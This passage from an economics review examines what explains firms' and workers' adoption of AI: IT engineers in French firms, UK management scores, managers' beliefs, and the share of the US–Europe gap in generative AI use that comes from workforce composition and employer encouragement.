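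The effect is also small. IT engineers made up 6.0% of the workforce at firms using AI and 1.5% at other firms, a gap that would explain a difference in adoption of less than one percentage point. The researchers calculated that if every firm without AI raised its share of IT engineers to the average among AI users in its sector, the average probability of using AI would rise from 10.1% to 10.6%. France would need 216,000 more IT engineers to do this, which is over half as many again as these firms employed and about 39 years' worth of graduates at the rate the researchers estimate. On the 2018 figures, a shortage of engineers therefore cannot be the main reason why nine in ten French firms did not use AI. The effect may still grow, as the researchers argue that effects are bound to look small early in a technology's spread.

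The exception is the IT services industry, where the same exercise raised the probability from 17% to 25%. IT engineers also predicted AI use in other services. In manufacturing, the estimate was about as large as in IT services but not statistically significant. It was far less precise because few manufacturers employed many IT engineers. Fontanelli and colleagues take the lack of significance as a sign that engineers matter less in manufacturing, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether engineers help factories to adopt AI.

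These studies don't show whether graduates matter more than engineers. In Denmark, 10 points more graduates raised adoption by 5.3 points, while in France, 10 points more IT engineers raised it by 1.5 points. But the estimates come from different countries and control for different factors, and graduates and engineers are partly the same people. A comparison within France is more useful. Having many highly qualified staff of other kinds made no clear difference there once the share of IT engineers was held constant.

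### Firms that build AI and firms that buy it

Firms that develop their own AI probably need more specialists than firms that buy it. Most AI users in the French survey had bought it from an outside supplier (9.6% of all firms), while 2.8% of firms had developed their own. About half of the developers also bought AI.

| France, 2018 | Firms that bought AI | Firms that developed AI |
|---|---|---|
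| Share of all firms | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Effect of 10 points more IT engineers | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
| The same effect relative to the share of firms | +9% | +25% |
| Effect of 10 points more engineers in other fields | −1.5 points | +0.4 points |

In percentage points, IT engineers raised the probability of buying AI slightly more than the probability of developing it. Relative to how common each activity was, their effect on developing AI was nearly three times as large as their effect on buying it. That ratio falls to about two when the researchers use staffing in 2011 to predict staffing in 2018, a method they regard as experimental for this comparison. In both estimates, buying AI did not remove the need for technical staff. A purchased system for forecasting demand still has to read the firm's own sales records, and usually only an IT engineer can connect the two.

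Engineers in other fields made a firm less likely to buy AI and, if anything, more likely to develop it. Fontanelli and colleagues infer that developing AI requires a broader range of skills, while buying it mainly requires people who can install it. An earlier study of French firms, Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), also found that buyers and developers relied on different kinds of human capital, and that developers tended to be younger firms. The negative effect on buying is still odd. Because the analysis compares firms only within very broad industries, the effect may partly reflect what engineering-heavy firms make, or a lack of suitable AI products for them in 2018.

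### Managers and founders

The knowledge of the people who decide whether to adopt AI could matter more than the average education of the staff. In France, the share of executives and other senior non-technical staff did not predict AI use. Among American listed companies, the mix of junior, middle and senior staff in 2010 did not predict AI investment either. But these studies, which are based on employee records, provide little evidence about managers' knowledge because they count managers without recording what they studied. They could not distinguish a firm whose founder trained as a software engineer from one whose founder trained as an accountant.

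Studies that measure the share of managers after firms adopt AI could also mislead. At American companies that invested one standard deviation more in AI, the share of middle managers fell by 0.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2018, and the share of senior managers fell by 0.7. A researcher surveying companies in 2018 might have found fewer managers at those with more AI and concluded that managers hold back adoption, when adoption may have reduced their share.

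Other evidence is indirect. Cette and colleagues cite Japanese research in which chief executives under 50 were more likely to adopt AI, but younger executives may differ in ambition or in the kind of firm they run as well as in technical training. Most of the American plant managers whom McElheran and colleagues surveyed in 2021 had held their jobs for more than five years, so their employers probably did not choose them for their knowledge of AI. Whether a plant had a manager who knew about AI may therefore have been largely luck.

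### What firms say stops them

About 43% of the same plant managers said cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 28% named the difficulty of finding business uses, 12% the level of AI expertise at the plant, 9% employees' attitudes, and only about 1% uncertainty about regulation or industry standards. These answers, taken at face value, indicate that a shortage of expertise was a fairly minor problem.

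But these answers overlap. Suppose a plant wants cameras that spot faulty parts, and a consultant offers to install them for $200,000. The manager declines and reports that cost is the barrier. A rival plant goes ahead because it has an engineer who can set up a similar system for $40,000. The first plant lacked expertise, but the survey recorded a problem with cost. A lack of expertise can also be why a firm finds no use for AI, since a manager who doesn't know what the software can do will struggle to think of a use for it.

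Firms that have never tried AI also have little reason to know what they lack. A firm may discover only during a trial that its data are disorganized and that nobody can judge the system's output. Cette and colleagues warn that wider use of AI could therefore increase reports of skill shortages. The firms that complain most about a lack of expertise might then be the ones furthest ahead in using AI. A firm that lacks both expertise and usable data may also report only one of these problems, and solving that one would not lead it to adopt AI.

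Even a common complaint, such as cost, cannot explain why some firms adopted AI if users and non-users make it equally often. Few of the American plant managers reported a lack of expertise, but plants whose managers did not report it used about 8% more AI, after allowing for the share of workers with degrees, management practices and other technology. McElheran and colleagues use this difference as an instrumental variable to estimate AI's effect on productivity. It is weaker evidence about what causes adoption, because a plant that has used AI for three years has had time to acquire the expertise.

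Eurostat asks firms across the EU similar questions. Cette and colleagues sorted the answers into costs, concerns about law, ethics and privacy, and a group they call mismatch, which covers a lack of expertise, poor data, incompatible technology and the view that AI would not be useful. Industries where more firms reported mismatch had lower AI adoption. This relationship became stronger between 2021 and 2025, while those for costs and for legal and privacy concerns became weaker. So the complaint that American plant managers made most often in 2021 has become a weaker predictor of adoption in Europe. The mismatch group is too broad to show how much of its relationship with adoption was due to a lack of expertise.

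### Has ready-made AI made specialists less important?

A French firm that bought AI in 2018 usually had to connect it to its own data, whereas an employee today can open a chatbot in a browser and paste in a letter. Calvino and colleagues cite OECD evidence from 2025 that nearly a third of small and medium-sized firms in some countries had recently used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. IT engineers made up only about 2% of the workforce at the average French firm in 2018, or less than one person in a firm of 40, so many of these small firms must have started using AI without a specialist.

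Most studies that measure specialist staff firm by firm use data that end too early to test this. The French data describe 2018, the American CV data end that same year, and the plant survey dates from 2021. The OECD data run to 2023 but, as the researchers acknowledge, do not fully capture the boom in generative AI.

The European industry data extend to 2025 and show no sign that skills have stopped mattering. Industries that had more IT training and IT specialists before 2021 later used more AI. The relationship was particularly clear for the use of at least three types of AI, which Cette and colleagues call extensive adoption. The growing importance of mismatch also fits poorly with the idea that anyone can now adopt AI without help. But industries with many IT specialists may have adopted more AI for other reasons, and the researchers did not test whether the specialists mattered less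 after ChatGPT appeared.

The answer probably depends on what counts as adoption. If a firm counts as an AI user when one employee has a chatbot subscription, employing specialists should become a weaker predictor of adoption over time. Specialists may matter as much as before for firms that want AI to read their customer records or act in their accounting system, because someone has to grant access, test the results and fix failures. Repeating the French analysis with a recent survey would test this if it separated firms that only use chatbots from those that connect AI to their own systems.

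## Are better-managed firms more likely to adopt AI?

British firms with high management scores were more likely than others to use AI in 2023. The ONS found that 9% of firms with at least ten employees used it that year, and that the rate was twice as high among the top tenth of firms by management score. Another ONS bulletin on the same survey found that only 3% of firms in the bottom tenth had adopted or tested AI.

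Firms with high management scores also tend to be larger, and larger firms use more AI for other reasons, so the ONS controlled for size, age, industry and region. It then predicted that an otherwise average firm had a 2% chance of using AI if its management score was at the 10th percentile, 8% at the median and 10% at the 90th percentile. Most of the difference is therefore between badly managed firms and those with typical management.

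The ONS measured management and AI use in the same survey, so it can't rule out that AI changed how firms were managed. For example, a firm that installs sales-forecasting software may start setting sales targets because it now has forecasts.

### Management in 2020 and AI in 2023

Coyle and colleagues tackle this problem by using firms' scores from 2020 to predict whether they used AI in 2023. In simplified form, their equation is

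probability of using AI in 2023 = a + b × (management score in 2020) + controls.

The regression controls for labour productivity in 2020, size, age, industry and region. Across 1,292 firms, the coefficient on the management score, b, is 0.263. This implies that a firm with the highest possible score was 26.3 percentage points more likely to use AI than a similar firm with the lowest, but few firms are near either extreme. A score one standard deviation (0.163) higher is associated with about a 4.3 percentage point higher chance of using AI (0.263 × 0.163 ≈ 0.043). Since roughly 32% of the firms in this analysis used AI, a firm one standard deviation above average had about a 36% chance of using it.

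AI users had a modestly higher average management score in 2020 (0.610) than other firms (0.586). A firm could close that gap by improving its answer to one of the 16 questions. The score and all the controls together explain only about 2% of the variation in AI use. Low figures are common when the outcome is yes or no, but a firm's score would still be little help in guessing whether it used AI.

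The estimate is also less certain than a sample of 1,292 suggests. Firms in the same industry may adopt AI together, perhaps because a supplier has launched a product for them, so Coyle and colleagues treat each industry as a cluster when they calculate the margin of error, and they list only eight industries. Their significance levels are consistent with eight clusters, because they report an estimate 3.06 times its standard error as significant at the 5% level, when it would normally be significant at 1%. With eight clusters, the 95% range for the 4.3-point difference runs from about 1 point to nearly 8. Even this range may be too narrow, because the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty when there are so few clusters. The researchers do not report using any of the available corrections for this.

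A different method gave similar results. It compared firms in the top half of management scores with similar firms in the bottom half, using four ways of matching them. Firms in the top half were between 5.3 and 10.2 percentage points more likely to use AI, although two of the four estimates were significant only at the 10% level.

It is harder to say whether management caused the difference. The survey first asked about AI in 2023, so the researchers could not exclude firms that already used it in 2020. The controls also omit workers' education and IT specialists, both of which predicted AI use in other countries. If firms with structured management practices also hire more engineers, the engineers may explain part of the result. The analysis also groups firms into only eight industries, so software companies probably share a category with hauliers. Yet 27% of information and communication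 firms used AI, three times the rate for services as a whole. Industry is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because the ONS used much finer categories and still found a clear link.

Productivity data give little support to the idea that well-managed firms adopt AI simply because they are more successful and can afford to experiment. Lourenze Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, found that productivity was distributed almost identically among AI users and other firms in 2023. In the main analysis by Coyle and colleagues, neither productivity nor foreign ownership predicted AI use. In 2021, AI users spent about four times as much as other firms on software and six times as much on advertising. But management still predicted AI use when the researchers controlled for this spending and for research and development, in a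 smaller group of firms that had the data.

### Firms that see no use for AI

Coyle and colleagues exclude from their main analysis the half of firms that said AI did not apply to their business. They argue that these firms never had a real decision to make about AI, so including them would confuse differences in management with differences in type of business.

However, whether a firm sees a use for AI may depend on how well it is managed. Suppose one wholesaler tracks late deliveries, notices that they rise when demand is hard to predict, and looks into forecasting software, while a similar wholesaler keeps no such figures and ticks "not applicable". Dropping the second firm removes a case in which management may have mattered most. City AM's *Britain’s bad bosses finally show some signs of improvement* reports that nearly three-quarters of the worst-managed tenth of firms said AI was not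 relevant to them. Some of them were surely right, but others may not have found a use for it. In 2023, 39% of UK firms reported difficulty identifying uses for AI, making it the most common barrier.

When Coyle and colleagues added the "not applicable" firms back, the coefficient fell from 0.263 to 0.206, and the share of firms using AI fell proportionally more, to about 11%. A management score 0.163 higher was then associated with AI use 3.4 percentage points higher. That is about 30% of the average rate, compared with 13% in the main analysis. Leaving these firms out therefore makes management look less important relative to the average rate of AI use.

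Management seems to predict whether firms try AI better than whether they keep it. The main analysis excludes firms that had tested AI without using it in their operations. If these count as adopters, the coefficient rises to 0.340. But when the researchers compared users only with testers, firms with higher management scores were no more likely to be users (the estimate was slightly negative but far from significant). Well-managed firms may try more and also drop more of what they try, or they may still have been testing AI when surveyed.

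Among firms that planned in 2023 to adopt AI the next year, the ONS found that 48% of those in the top tenth of management scores did so, compared with 31% of those with median scores and 17% of those in the second-lowest tenth. The ONS describes this as better-managed firms following through on their plans. But 27% of all firms without a plan also adopted AI in 2024, compared with 38% of those with one, so well-managed firms may have adopted more AI whether or not they had planned to. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing adoption rates among well-managed firms with and without plans.

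Better-managed firms were also more likely to say they lacked AI expertise, probably because they had looked into AI more closely. Among the best-managed tenth of firms, 21% cited this as a barrier, compared with 12% of the worst-managed tenth.

### Is the link specific to AI?

Coyle and colleagues make the stronger claim that management practices predict the use of AI in a way that they do not predict the use of most other technologies. A link found only with AI would be harder to attribute to well-managed firms being better at everything, because in that case their management scores should predict the use of every technology.

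The table shows the coefficient on the 2020 management score for each technology in the survey. Cloud computing means renting computing power and software over the internet, and specialised equipment includes computer-controlled machine tools.

| Technology | Share using it, main analysis | Coefficient, main analysis | Coefficient with "not applicable" firms included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 0.263 | 0.206 |
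| Cloud computing | 93% | 0.115 | 0.299 |
| Specialised software | 93% | 0.008 (not significant) | 0.299 |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 0.023 (not significant) | 0.163 |
| Robotics | 40% | −0.018 (not significant) | 0.065 (10% level) |

In the main analysis, which excludes firms that answered "not applicable" for a technology, management clearly predicts the use of only AI and cloud computing. When those firms are included, it predicts the use of all five technologies, and the coefficients for cloud computing and software are larger than the one for AI. The ONS found much the same in its own analysis, where the management score predicted the use of all five and was associated with a larger change in the probability of using specialised software than of using AI. The claim that the link is specific to AI therefore depends on excluding firms that saw no use for a technology.

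Another problem with the main analysis is that almost every firm in it already used cloud computing, so cloud use had little room to rise. A score 0.163 higher went with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in cloud use and 4.3 points in AI use. The smaller rise would cut the share of firms without cloud computing by about a quarter, from 7.3% to 5.4%, while the larger one would cut the share without AI by only about a sixteenth. Coyle and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect.

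Robotics is a fairer comparison, because only 40% of the firms in that analysis used robots. The difference between AI and robotics is probably real. The researchers set out to test whether the coefficients for AI and the other technologies were equal, but they do not report the test. In a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent, the gap between AI and robotics is about 2.6 times its standard error, just past the usual significance threshold for eight clusters. The gap between AI and cloud computing is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

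Converting the right-hand column into odds, which roughly allows for how common each technology is, changes the pattern. A management score 0.163 higher goes with odds of use about 40% higher for AI, 44% for cloud computing and 34% for specialised software, but only 11% to 13% for robots and specialised equipment. On these figures, management is linked to the use of digital technologies in general, and much less to the use of machinery. That would fit the older research on computers, in which well-managed firms also adopted more IT.

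Coyle and colleagues give several reasons why AI might still be different. AI systems can become less accurate as conditions change, so someone must keep checking them. Their output is often a prediction or a draft, which staff must decide how to use. Good uses also depend on the details of a firm's work. But the researchers also accept that AI may have stood out because it was new. Firms adopting a mature technology can copy their competitors, and vendors have had time to make it simple to use, so good management may matter less. If so, the link between management and AI adoption should weaken as more firms adopt AI. UK adoption rose from about 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026), so researchers could test this with a new wave of the management survey.

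The newer version of the study changes little. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, a set of conference slides from September, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a coefficient of 0.275 instead of 0.263. They describe AI as "more associated" with organisational capital than other technologies are, which is easier to defend than the claim that only AI is linked to it. But in the abstract of the revised working paper, published two weeks later, they still called the relationship "specific to AI".

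### Which practices predict AI use?

The overall score combines routines that may have little to do with one another, so Coyle and colleagues repeated their main analysis for each of its four parts.

| Part of the 2020 score | Coefficient | Difference in AI use per standard deviation | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key performance indicators | 0.219 | 4.4 points | 10% level |
| Targets | 0.165 | 3.5 points | 1% level |
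| Continuous improvement | 0.096 | 1.8 points | Not significant |
| Employment practices | 0.083 | 1.9 points | Not significant |

Firms that tracked more performance indicators and set clearer targets were more likely to use AI later. Coyle and colleagues suggest that shared performance figures help departments agree on where to use AI and tell whether it is working. They also mention another explanation, that firms which already monitor their workers closely may want AI to monitor them more.

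The ranking of the four parts is uncertain, however. The estimates for performance indicators and continuous improvement differ by about as much as chance alone would produce. Firms that track many indicators may also have more data. When the researchers allowed for how many kinds of data analysis each firm used, the coefficient on performance indicators fell from 0.219 to 0.137 and was no longer significant, while the one on targets held up better, at 0.136. This check may be too strict, since it counts "algorithmic models", which some firms would call AI, as a kind of data analysis.

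The order is different again in the larger 2023 sample. When all four parts were analysed together, continuous improvement had the strongest link with AI use, followed by targets and performance indicators. Firms with more structured employment practices, meaning how they promote, train and deal with poor performers, used slightly less AI than firms that were otherwise equally well managed. The analysis measures management practices and AI use in the same year, so Coyle and colleagues warn that AI may have changed some of the practices. Still, the results do not support their advice to concentrate management training on indicators and targets rather than on continuous improvement.

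McElheran and colleagues report that management practices and production process design both affected AI adoption in American manufacturing. They also found that older plants gave up some structured management practices after adopting AI. If British firms did the same, a survey that measures management and AI use in the same year would make AI users look less well managed than they were before adopting it. This may be one reason for the negative link between AI use and employment practices in the 2023 data.

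Among 574 firms with several sites in the British survey, those that let individual sites introduce new products were 5.6 percentage points more likely to use AI than those that decided at headquarters, after controlling for management scores. Coyle and colleagues suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting uses for AI. Headquarters can decide whether to buy a robot by comparing its price with the wages it would save, but it may not know which tasks at each site, such as writing reports, AI could help with.

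The study's results do not fit that contrast with robots. Local control over products predicted robot use at least as strongly as it predicted AI use, by 7.9 points, though this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Local control over hiring had nearly the same link with AI as local control over products, at 5.2 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Firms that leave product decisions to their sites may also differ in other ways. In a franchise, for example, each site may experiment independently, and Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the result.

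### Do managers influence whether their staff use AI?

A firm can adopt AI while most of its staff ignore it, so measuring the influence of individual managers requires evidence from workers. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least a few times a week. That difference is large, since only 27% of all employees used AI that often by early 2026.

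Trust in leadership also predicted frequent use, but by less than 2 points per standard deviation. Most other features of the workplace, such as feeling respected or connected to its culture, made little difference once Makridis accounted for whether employees saw a clear strategy. Employees who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to see a clear strategy. Makridis infers that employees judge their employer's strategy by how managers communicate day to day rather than by formal announcements.

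But using AI may also make employees more aware of their employer's AI strategy. Frequent users have probably read the company's rules on AI, while people who never use it may not know the rules exist. Employers are also more likely to write a strategy where AI suits the work. About 60% of employees in technology used AI frequently, compared with 15% in hospitality, travel and food. Makridis's main controls cover personal characteristics, not industry or occupation. The study follows people over time and as they change employers, which would help with both problems, but it uses these comparisons to study engagement and burnout, not whether people start using AI. A Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026 also linked managers' support to more frequent AI use.

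An experiment with managers provides stronger evidence on cause. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and the UK to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another summarised research on how it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

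The video about job losses reduced managers' willingness to adopt AI or recommend it at work by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who saw it were less willing than the average manager who saw the neutral video. They did not plan to replace staff with AI, and their hiring plans also became slightly more cautious. The video about productivity had no clear effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI, but it did make managers whose teams made little use of AI more willing to recommend it.

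Merritt and colleagues randomly assigned managers to videos, so they can be confident that the information changed what managers said. However, they asked about intentions straight after a short video, which managers may have forgotten by the time they next had to choose a tool. They also did not measure whether the managers' staff used more or less AI. Finally, the experiment tested managers' beliefs, which a management score does not measure. A firm could track every indicator and set clear targets but still be slow to adopt AI because its middle managers fear for their teams' jobs.

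## How much of the gap in AI use between countries comes from skills and management?

In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI at work, compared with an average of 32% in six European countries. Prices explain little of this gap. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and the basic version was free in all seven countries. Bick and colleagues looked instead at what kinds of workers and firms each country has and how those firms manage their staff.

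The evidence comes from online surveys of workers in the United States, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. About 5,000 workers per country answered in mid-2025 and about 3,000 in early 2026. The researchers weighted the answers to match official figures for age, education and other characteristics. People who join online panels may still be keener on technology than other workers, but this is probably true in every country, so it should distort the gaps in AI use between countries less than the estimated level of use in each one.

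In 2026, the share of workers using AI ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK. About 5.2% of all American working hours involved AI, compared with 1.5% to 2.8% in the European countries. Between the two surveys, the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by no more than 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy.

### Splitting the gap in two

The same kinds of workers use AI most in all seven countries. On average, graduates were 25 percentage points more likely to use it than other workers, and people aged 45 or under were 14 points more likely than older ones. The difference between men and women was about 4 points. In every country, more than half of workers in computing and mathematical occupations used AI, compared with fewer than 27% in personal services. In the United States, the rate was 53% at workplaces with more than 250 employees and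 26% at those with fewer than ten.

A country with more graduates, programmers and large workplaces should therefore have more AI users, even if similar workers behave in the same way everywhere. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that two economists published separately in 1973, estimates how much of a gap comes from such differences in composition. Let A be the share of workers using AI, X the make-up of the workforce, and β the difference that each characteristic makes to the probability of using AI, including a baseline for everyone. Then

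A(Europe) − A(US) = [X(Europe) − X(US)] × β(US) + X(Europe) × [β(Europe) − β(US)].

The first term is the part of the gap due to composition. The second is the part due to similar workers using AI at different rates. The draft by Bick and colleagues prints X(US) in the second term, which would make the two terms add up to the wrong total, but this does not affect the first term.

A simplified example with invented numbers uses only one characteristic, whether a worker has a degree.

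| | Workers with degrees | Graduates using AI | Others using AI | All workers using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 60% | 35% | 45% |
| Europe | 30% | 50% | 25% | 32.5% |

The share of people who use AI is 12.5 percentage points lower in Europe than in the United States. The share of graduates is 10 points lower in Europe, and in the United States a degree raises the probability of using AI by 25 points, so the difference in education accounts for 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points of the gap. The other 10 points arise because Europeans use AI less than Americans with the same education.

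In the real data, which for this calculation cover only employees, the average gap was 10.9 points. Composition accounted for 6.1 points, or about 55% of the gap. Of those 6.1 points, about 2 came from education, age and sex, and the other 4.1 came from occupation, industry and workplace size. The remaining 4.8 points of the gap were unexplained.

Skills may explain more than 2 points of the gap, because the calculation compares people in the same occupation, and a degree is often what got them into it. If a graduate becomes a financial analyst and uses AI because analysts do, much of that is counted as an effect of occupation. The full 6.1 points would be too high a figure for the skills the survey measured, because it includes workplace size, which isn't a skill. The survey also recorded degrees but not AI expertise or knowledge of the business, so if American graduates know more about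 AI than European graduates do, that difference is in the unexplained part of the gap.

The estimate also depends on using American values for β. AI use rises more steeply with workplace size in the United States than in Germany, France or Italy, so using European values would probably reduce the share of the gap attributed to composition. In Brookings' podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), recorded two months after the draft appeared, Adam Blandin, one of the researchers, said composition accounts for between a third and a half of the gap.

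Countries also vary widely around the average. The mix of workers and firms accounts for Sweden's entire gap with the United States, but a large part of the gap remains unexplained in Germany, France and Italy. The UK's workforce is slightly better suited to AI than the American one, and the UK would have even fewer AI users if it had America's mix of workers and firms.

Some of the unexplained gap may reflect differences in the tasks workers do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that US workers use AI most for tasks such as data analysis, interpretation and writing. The decomposition sorts workers into 22 broad occupations, and people in the same occupation may do quite different tasks. It would treat an American office manager who spends the morning writing reports the same as an Italian one who spends it on the phone to suppliers.

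### Management scores and AI use

Bick and colleagues suspected that management might explain much of the rest, as it seemed to with computers. They first compared countries, using average scores from the World Management Survey. Across eight European countries, the correlation between a country's score and the share of its firms using AI for any purpose was 0.81. For AI use in production, they could also include the United States, and the correlation across the nine countries was 0.83.

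These correlations are high but imprecise. With only eight countries, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value between about 0.25 and 0.96. Poland and Greece had some of the lowest management scores and the lowest AI use, but they are also poorer than most of the others, and richer countries tend to use more AI. Eight or nine countries are too few to separate the effect of management from that of income, education and other factors that vary with them.

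The scores come from interviews with manufacturers in 2013 and 2014. They may be out of date and may not describe banks or hospitals, although a country's manufacturing scores tend to resemble its scores in other sectors. One advantage of their age is that generative AI cannot have influenced them.

The worker survey offers many more observations. In early 2026, employees rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that their employer links rewards to individual performance, promotes people on performance rather than length of service, and acts when someone consistently performs poorly. The personnel management index is the average of the three answers. Workers whose index was one standard deviation higher were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) reports that the relationship holds within each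 of the seven countries, so it does not simply reflect America's high scores and high use.

The 9.6 points are for all workers pooled, without adjusting for their jobs or education. A positive relationship remained when the researchers controlled for country, demographics and firm characteristics, but part of the 9.6 points probably comes from the kinds of firms that reward performance. For example, a consultancy may reward performance more than a school does and also have more use for a chatbot.

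### Encouragement, tools and training

The same survey asked whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, gave them an AI tool or trained them to use it. Employees who gave their employer a high index were more likely to report all three. Encouragement predicted use best. Among employees who received none of the three, 10% used AI, compared with 21% of those who received only a tool and 47% of those who received only encouragement.

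Neither training nor the management index predicted AI use once the St. Louis Fed economists and their co-authors had accounted for encouragement and tools. Training may still help people use AI well, rather than start using it. The researchers infer that well-managed firms actively promote AI, rather than just rewarding good work and waiting for staff to discover it.

According to Bick and colleagues, about 48% of American employees said their employer encouraged AI use, twice the share in France and Italy. In the United States, 42% had both encouragement and an AI tool, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

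When the researchers added encouragement to the decomposition, encouragement and composition together accounted for about 90% of the average gap. The share was above 95% in five of the six European countries and 67% in the UK. The researchers left out tools because the 2025 survey had no questions about them.

Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the gap, but this cannot be added to the 55% for composition. If the two together explain 90%, the contribution of composition must have fallen to around 10% once encouragement was included. For example, a programmer at a large American software company has a degree, works in an occupation that uses AI heavily, and probably has an employer who encourages it. The first decomposition attributes her AI use to her education, job and workplace, while the second attributes it mostly to encouragement. Yet her employer may encourage AI because its staff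 are skilled enough to benefit. Skills would then be the underlying cause, but the second decomposition would attribute their effect to encouragement.

In the paper, the 80% attributed to encouragement is a share of the whole gap. Sadun (2026) describes it that way once in the slides *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, but also once as a share of what composition leaves unexplained. In that case, encouragement would explain only about 36% of the whole gap.

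### Does encouragement cause AI use?

Employees reported both their own AI use and their employer's attitude to it. As in Makridis's survey, frequent users may notice more of what their employer says about AI. Education, age, sex, occupation, industry and workplace size together explained 16% to 19% of the variation in AI use within each country. Adding employer encouragement raised this to between 42% and 47%, so that one question predicted more than all the others combined. Encouragement may be a powerful cause of AI use, or the question may partly measure AI use itself.

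Employers may also start encouraging AI after their staff have taken it up. Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, compares top-down adoption, where a firm buys a tool and rolls it out, with bottom-up adoption, where workers find a tool, colleagues copy them, and managers eventually notice and approve or restrict it. Personal computers often spread from the bottom up. In 1983 *PC Magazine* described employees smuggling them into offices and claiming them on expenses as "paperweights and office supplies". If chatbots spread the same way, American employers might encourage AI more because more of their staff already use it.

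Employers have little direct control over AI use outside work, and differences in that use suggest that at least part of the gap between countries comes from something other than employers. About 61% of American workers used generative AI in their own time, compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. Bick and colleagues found that the American rate exceeded the European ones by 11% to 41% outside work and by 18% to 68% at work, in relative terms. The larger gap at work is consistent with employers mattering, but the gap outside work is also sizeable. People may learn to use a chatbot at work and then use it at home, so encouragement from employers could explain some of the personal gap too.

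Reverse causation would make encouragement less important than it appears, but the regressions may also understate the importance of management. If good management leads a firm to encourage AI use, and encouragement leads staff to use AI, then controlling for encouragement will remove this effect of management. Suppose that a management index one standard deviation higher made encouragement 20 percentage points more likely, and that encouragement raised AI use by 40 points. Better management would then raise AI use by 8 points, all of it through encouragement, and a regression that held encouragement constant would show no effect of management.

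The data fit this account, but they would also fit a firm whose ambitious new chief executive introduced bonuses and AI in the same year, without either leading to the other. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that bonuses and AI use may both reflect some deeper feature of the organisation. A large employer could test whether encouragement works by asking randomly chosen managers to encourage AI use and comparing their teams with the rest. This wouldn't show why some firms encourage AI use and others don't.

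David Skidmore's summary of the paper by Bick and colleagues for the Brookings conference goes further than the evidence by attributing most of the gap to management practices. The researchers' decomposition included encouragement but not the management index, and encouragement may or may not result from good management. If each standard deviation of the index raises AI use by 9.6 points, the average European index would have to be half a standard deviation below the American one for management to account for the 4.8 points that composition left unexplained. The difference would have to be larger if the type of firm explains some of the 9.6 points.

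### Why do studies disagree about personnel practices?

The positive result for personnel management conflicts with two studies of firms. In the UK, Coyle and colleagues found no significant link between employment practices and later AI use, and McElheran and colleagues found a negative one in American factories.

| | Bick and colleagues | Coyle and colleagues | McElheran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
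| Who described the practices | Employees | Whoever completed the firm's form | Plant managers |
| Who or what uses AI | Individual workers | Firms | Factories |
| Type of AI | Generative | Any | Mostly predictive |
| Date of AI use | 2026 | 2023 | 2021 |
| Link with personnel practices | Positive | Positive but not significant | Negative |

The British and worker results differ less than their statistical significance suggests, because an estimate that isn't significant may still be positive. In the British analysis, an employment score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rate of AI use 1.9 percentage points higher, about 6% of the average rate. In the worker survey, the 9.6-point difference is about 28% of the average rate. The worker figure is still more than four times as large relative to the average, but it has fewer controls.

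One likely reason is that the studies measure different decisions. A firm counts as an AI user when one department adopts it, but a worker counts only if they use it themselves. Bonuses and promotions may persuade more employees to use a chatbot without affecting whether their firm has any AI. The type of AI probably matters too, because an employee can usually ignore a chatbot, while a camera that inspects parts on a production line works whether or not the operator is motivated by bonuses or the prospect of promotion.

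Who answers a survey probably matters too. Managers describe the firm's official rules, while employees describe how those rules have affected them. Someone who was recently promoted is more likely to believe that promotion depends on performance. If ambitious employees also try new tools sooner, the worker survey would show a positive link even among people with the same employer and rules.

Differences between sectors explain the British result less convincingly, since the British data include services as well as manufacturing. They might help explain the negative American result, although that may also reflect older plants giving up structured practices after adopting AI. The British survey could test the first explanation by asking firms what share of their employees use AI. If firms with performance-based promotion have a larger share of users but are no more likely to have at least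 one user, the studies would not really conflict.

### Why might European employers encourage AI less?

Sadun asks whether European firms encourage AI use less because they are badly organised or because they are adapting sensibly to the rules they work under. If AI would let a French firm do the same work with fewer people, but the firm cannot easily dismiss or move staff, it gains less from AI than an American competitor would. A manager at that firm who does not promote AI may be making a reasonable decision, and teaching the manager American methods would change little.

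Silicon Continent gives three reasons why European firms score lower on management: weaker competition lets badly run firms survive, more firms are run by the families that own them, and job protection is strict. Job protection affects the worker index almost by definition, because one of the index's three questions is whether employers act on poor performance. Bruno Pellegrino and Luigi Zingales have argued that it can be rational for Italian firms to promote managers for loyalty, because contracts are hard to enforce in Italy and personal connections matter. They say this practice kept Italian firms from making full use of computers.

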